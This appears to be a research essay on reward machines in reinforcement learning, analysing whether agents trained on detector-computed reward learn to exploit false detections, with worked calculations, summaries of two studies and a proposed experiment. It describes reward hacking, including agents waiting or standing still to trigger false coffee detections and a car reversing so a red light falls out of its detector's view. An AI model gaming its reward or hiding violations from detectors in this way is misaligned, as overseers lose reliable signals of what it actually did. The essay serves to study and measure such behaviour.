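An agent that trains on machine reward is rewarded for the events its detectors report, whether or not they happened. If a detector reliably reports coffee where there is none, the agent could learn to go there for the reward. This would be reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward".

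### What counts as exploitation

An agent exploits a detector when training steers its policy toward situations where the detector errs, so that machine reward rises while environment reward does not. To test for this, an experimenter has to log, during training, machine reward, environment reward and how often the detector errs in the situations the policy reaches. The experimenter also has to compare the error counts with those of a baseline, such as a policy trained on environment reward in the same grid.

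*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a related formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Separate logs would reveal a gap between the training reward and the true reward, but not whether the policy had sought out the errors that caused it.

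Noise can produce the same gap without any exploitation. If the detector falsely detects coffee while a well-trained agent is on its way to the coffee machine, the agent goes to the office too early, but it did nothing to cause the error. The attacks that Nodari studied don't show exploitation either, because an outsider causes the errors.

### When seeking an error pays

Suppose the agent stays where it is until the coffee detector fires falsely, then walks to the office. If errors are independent, with a per-step error rate e, the wait lasts 1/e steps on average. With a discount factor γ, waiting multiplies the eventual machine reward by an average of

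γe / (1 − γ + γe).

A trip for real coffee that adds k moves multiplies it by γᵏ. Setting the two equal gives the longest detour still worth making. The table uses γ = 0.99 and the coffee error rates calculated earlier.

| Error rate per step | Average wait | Average discount from waiting | Equivalent detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 478 steps | 0.17 | 175 moves |
| 0.47% | 213 steps | 0.32 | 114 moves |
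| 1.85% | 54 steps | 0.65 | 43 moves |

The equivalent detour is shorter than the average wait because some false firings come early, and discounting gives those more weight.

On a 12 by 9 grid without walls, no two cells are more than 19 moves apart, so fetching real coffee adds at most 38 moves. Walls lengthen some routes, but in the short Coffee episode fetching the coffee adds only two moves. At 0.47%, fetching real coffee is therefore better than waiting. Waiting could be better if the coffee machine were out of reach or surrounded by decorations.

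An agent has far more to gain from an error that recurs in one place. Suppose the detector always wrongly reports coffee in the cell between the agent's starting cell and the office. Walking directly to the office then takes two moves and earns a discounted machine reward of 0.99, while actually delivering coffee takes four moves and earns 0.97. A policy that maximises machine reward will therefore skip the coffee in every episode, even though the environment gives no reward for the direct walk.

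If the agent receives only environment reward, neither kind of detector error earns it extra reward. False firings can still mislead the agent about its progress, but training gives it no incentive to look for them.

A learner that must fit every trace also makes detector errors harder to exploit, because the first successful exploit is a counterexample to its current reward machine. ISA relearns the machine immediately, so the agent has no time to practise the exploit on the old one.

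However, the learner may not find a replacement. The genuine delivery (left, right, down, down) now has the labels ⟨{coffee}, {}, {coffee}, {office}⟩. An agent that moves down, up, down, down records the same labels without ever getting coffee. No machine can fit both traces, with or without compression. If the learner then falls back on its last machine, as Verginis and colleagues suggest, and the agent trains on machine reward, the exploit can persist.

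### Standing still to gain confidence

Parac and colleagues' example of an agent bumping against a wall shows how exploitation could work through a belief. After one firing, the agent believes with probability 0.6513 that it has coffee. It treats every later firing as a separate chance of having collected some, so after k firings its belief is

1 − (1 − 0.6513)ᵏ.

This reproduces the published figures, although the correct one stays at 0.65 throughout.

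In Prob-IRM, an agent that reaches the office with this belief receives machine reward of about the same amount, if the office detector is perfect. Each extra firing discounts the reward by one more step.

| Firings in the same cell | Agent's belief | Machine reward after discounting the wait | Correct belief if later readings are copies | Correct belief if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
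| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.65 | over 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 | over 0.999 |

By this calculation, the agent earns the most machine reward by standing still until the detector has fired four times. A fifth firing would add less reward than the extra step would take away. Machine reward rises from 0.65 to 0.96, while expected environment reward falls slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63, because the delivery comes three steps later. An agent that learned this plan would meet the definition of exploitation.

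The last column shows that the fault lies in how the agent combines its readings. If detector errors were independent, a second firing in the same cell would be strong evidence of a coffee machine, and the agent's belief of 0.88 would be too low. A second reading without a firing should then lower the probability to about 0.02, but the agent's belief stays at 0.65 because the Coffee reward machine has no edge back from u₁ to u₀.

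Prob-IRM relearns its machine when the average −ln(p) exceeds 0.6, which limits how often the agent could use the trick. A false delivery after one firing contributes about 1.05, so such deliveries could make up 57% of episodes without triggering relearning if the machine predicted all the other episodes perfectly. A false delivery after three firings contributes 3.16, which lowers the limit to 19%.

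All this shows only that agents have an incentive to exploit detector errors. The wall example is a calculation about belief updates, not an observation of a trained agent.

### Agents with a correct machine and noisy detectors

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained agents that had the correct machine but could not see the true labels. The agents received environment reward during training. They tracked their progress with an "abstraction model", a noisy source of information such as a sensor or a neural network. The study compares three ways of using it:

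- **Naive** treats the model's best guess at each label as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- **Independent Belief Updating (IBU)** keeps a probability for each machine state. The new probability of state u is the sum of b(v) · m(L) over every old state v and label L with δᵘ(v, L) = u, where b is the old belief and m(L) is the model's probability for the label.
- **Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM)** predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network.

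IBU makes the same mistake as the agent at the wall. In Gold Mining, one of the four test environments, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it digs in a cell that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig in the same cell raises that belief to 0.51, even though digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold.

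Li and colleagues prove that when part of the environment is hidden, IBU can fail whatever abstraction model it uses. In their counterexample, the agent first gets an uninformative observation and correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to the machine having advanced. It then learns for certain that the event that would have advanced the machine never happened. The correct probability is now 0, but IBU can't go below 0.5 because the machine has no edge leading back. TDM doesn't have this limitation.

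The other environments are harder:

- In **Traffic Light**, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home. It gets a delayed penalty for running a red light, and its camera only faces forwards.
- In **Kitchen**, it has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. It can't see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen.
- In **Colour Matching**, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches an instruction, then enter a portal.

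For these three, Li and colleagues trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per environment. They compared the methods with an agent that saw the true labels and one that had only a memory of its observations. Over eight runs, TDM performed nearly as well as the agent with true labels in every environment, while the memory-only agent made little progress. Naive and IBU did well in some environments and badly in others.

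| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
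| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The Kitchen failure follows from the same arithmetic. Each chore starts out done with probability 1/3, so all three are done at the start in only one episode out of 27. IBU counts each step outside as a new chance that a chore is done, so after t steps it gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of being done. After ten steps, the probability it gives to all three being done is about 95%.

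### False beliefs or a search for errors?

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to false beliefs, and their design supports this. Every agent received environment reward, so a false success earned it nothing. They also prove that replacing the abstraction model with another doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so exploiting its errors is never part of an optimal policy in their setting.

The trained agents were not always optimal, and some of their behavior looks like exploitation. The IBU agent dug repeatedly, which raised its belief that it had gold without bringing it any more gold. This probably happened because the Gold Mining agents estimate a value for each machine state and weight it by their belief in that state. A higher belief in having gold therefore raises the agent's value estimate, even though the belief itself earns no reward. In this environment, Li and colleagues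 set the probability of gold at 0.8 for the real gold cells and at 0.6 and 0.3 for the two pyrite cells. The Naive agent treats anything above 0.5 as certain, so it values the nearby 0.6 cell as highly as real gold.

The reversing car comes closest to exploiting detector errors. When the agent drives backwards, the light is out of view, and the Naive method treats it as not red because red is usually the less likely colour. Reversing therefore hides the agent's violations from the detector. But the environment still imposes the penalty, so the agent gains nothing from hiding the light. According to Li and colleagues, it reverses to get through the junction faster.

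If the same agent trained on machine reward, it would receive no penalty when the detector missed a red light, and it could exploit the error by reversing to increase its reward. The study doesn't include this run.

Colour Matching provides some evidence that agents may avoid detector errors rather than exploit them. The models' predictions there are least certain when the agent is near the distance at which it counts as having reached a pillar. Li and colleagues think the trained agents got around this by driving closer.

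They also tested GPT-4o, a vision-language model, as a detector in Traffic Light and found it nearly as effective as a network trained on true labels. They ran it only on fixed trajectories from a random policy, so no agent could learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Agents paid by learned detectors

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, set up an experiment in which an agent could gain reward by exploiting detector errors. They gave the agent a correct reward machine and trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect the propositions. The agent learned only from the reward the machine computed from the network's labels, plus a shaping reward based on estimates of how close the agent was to the next event. They scored the trained policies against the true labels.

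The network's label depends only on the current state of the environment, so an agent can reproduce an error by returning to the state where it occurred. The agents had between 2.5 and 20 million training steps to find such errors.

Li and colleagues used two domains. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid of coloured shapes, with 5,000 random trajectories as labelled data. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, with 350 trajectories that they recorded by steering the arm. On all four GeoGrid tasks, the agents reached at least 94% of the best known true return. Li and colleagues report that optimising the agent's own reward also improved its true return in every case, which is evidence against large-scale exploitation.

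The evidence is weaker where the detectors could make more errors. Li and colleagues describe the agent's reward in GeoGrid as nearly perfect, so the agent had little to exploit there. On one DrawerWorld task, revealing a green box and lifting it, the average true return was 0.61 out of a possible 1. This average doesn't distinguish ordinary failures from episodes in which the detectors reported a success that hadn't happened. Their learning curves plot the agent's own reward next to its true reward, so a persistent gap on this task would be a reason to look at individual episodes.

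One of their comparison methods produced such a gap. It uses a single recurrent network, with no reward machine or separate event detectors, to predict the reward for each task from the agent's observations. In DrawerWorld, policies trained on this predicted reward earned a high return by the network's estimate and close to zero by the true labels. That satisfies the part of the definition about the two rewards. It is less clear whether training steered the policies towards the network's errors, because a bad enough network might reward almost anything the arm does.

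A reward machine may make exploitation harder than a single reward network does. To fake a three-stage task, the agent has to make a detector fire falsely at every stage, or at one stage while completing the others properly. The detectors also have simpler events to learn. For instance, many of the labelled trajectories show the arm picking up one box, but none shows it picking up all three in order. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, since the two methods differ in other ways too.

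Li and colleagues list reward hacking among the limitations of their method. They warn that wrong labels could lead to "unintended or harmful behaviours", and that an attacker could craft inputs to flip a proposition. They leave the effect of unclear propositions to future work.

There doesn't seem to be a published direct test of whether agents exploit detector errors when their reward machine came from a learner that must fit every trace. Work on learned detectors is spread across several fields, though, so such a test may exist elsewhere.

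### The missing measurement

The Coffee task would be enough for a first test. An experimenter could pick one cell slightly closer to the agent's route than the real coffee machine and make the detector always falsely report coffee there. One group of agents would train on machine reward and another on environment reward. A second grid would have independent errors at the same average rate. In each episode, the experimenter would record both rewards, visits to the false cell, and steps spent waiting.

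If the calculations above are right, agents trained on machine reward should visit the false cell in almost every episode, and agents trained on environment reward should not. In the grid with independent errors, a policy can't change the error rate per step, so it could seek errors only by waiting for a false firing. Neither group should spend time doing this.

Relearning would cut any exploit short, so one version of the experiment should freeze the learned machine and test whether the policy exploits it. Another should keep the learner running and record how many episodes each machine lasts before it is replaced and whether the search ends in a contradiction.
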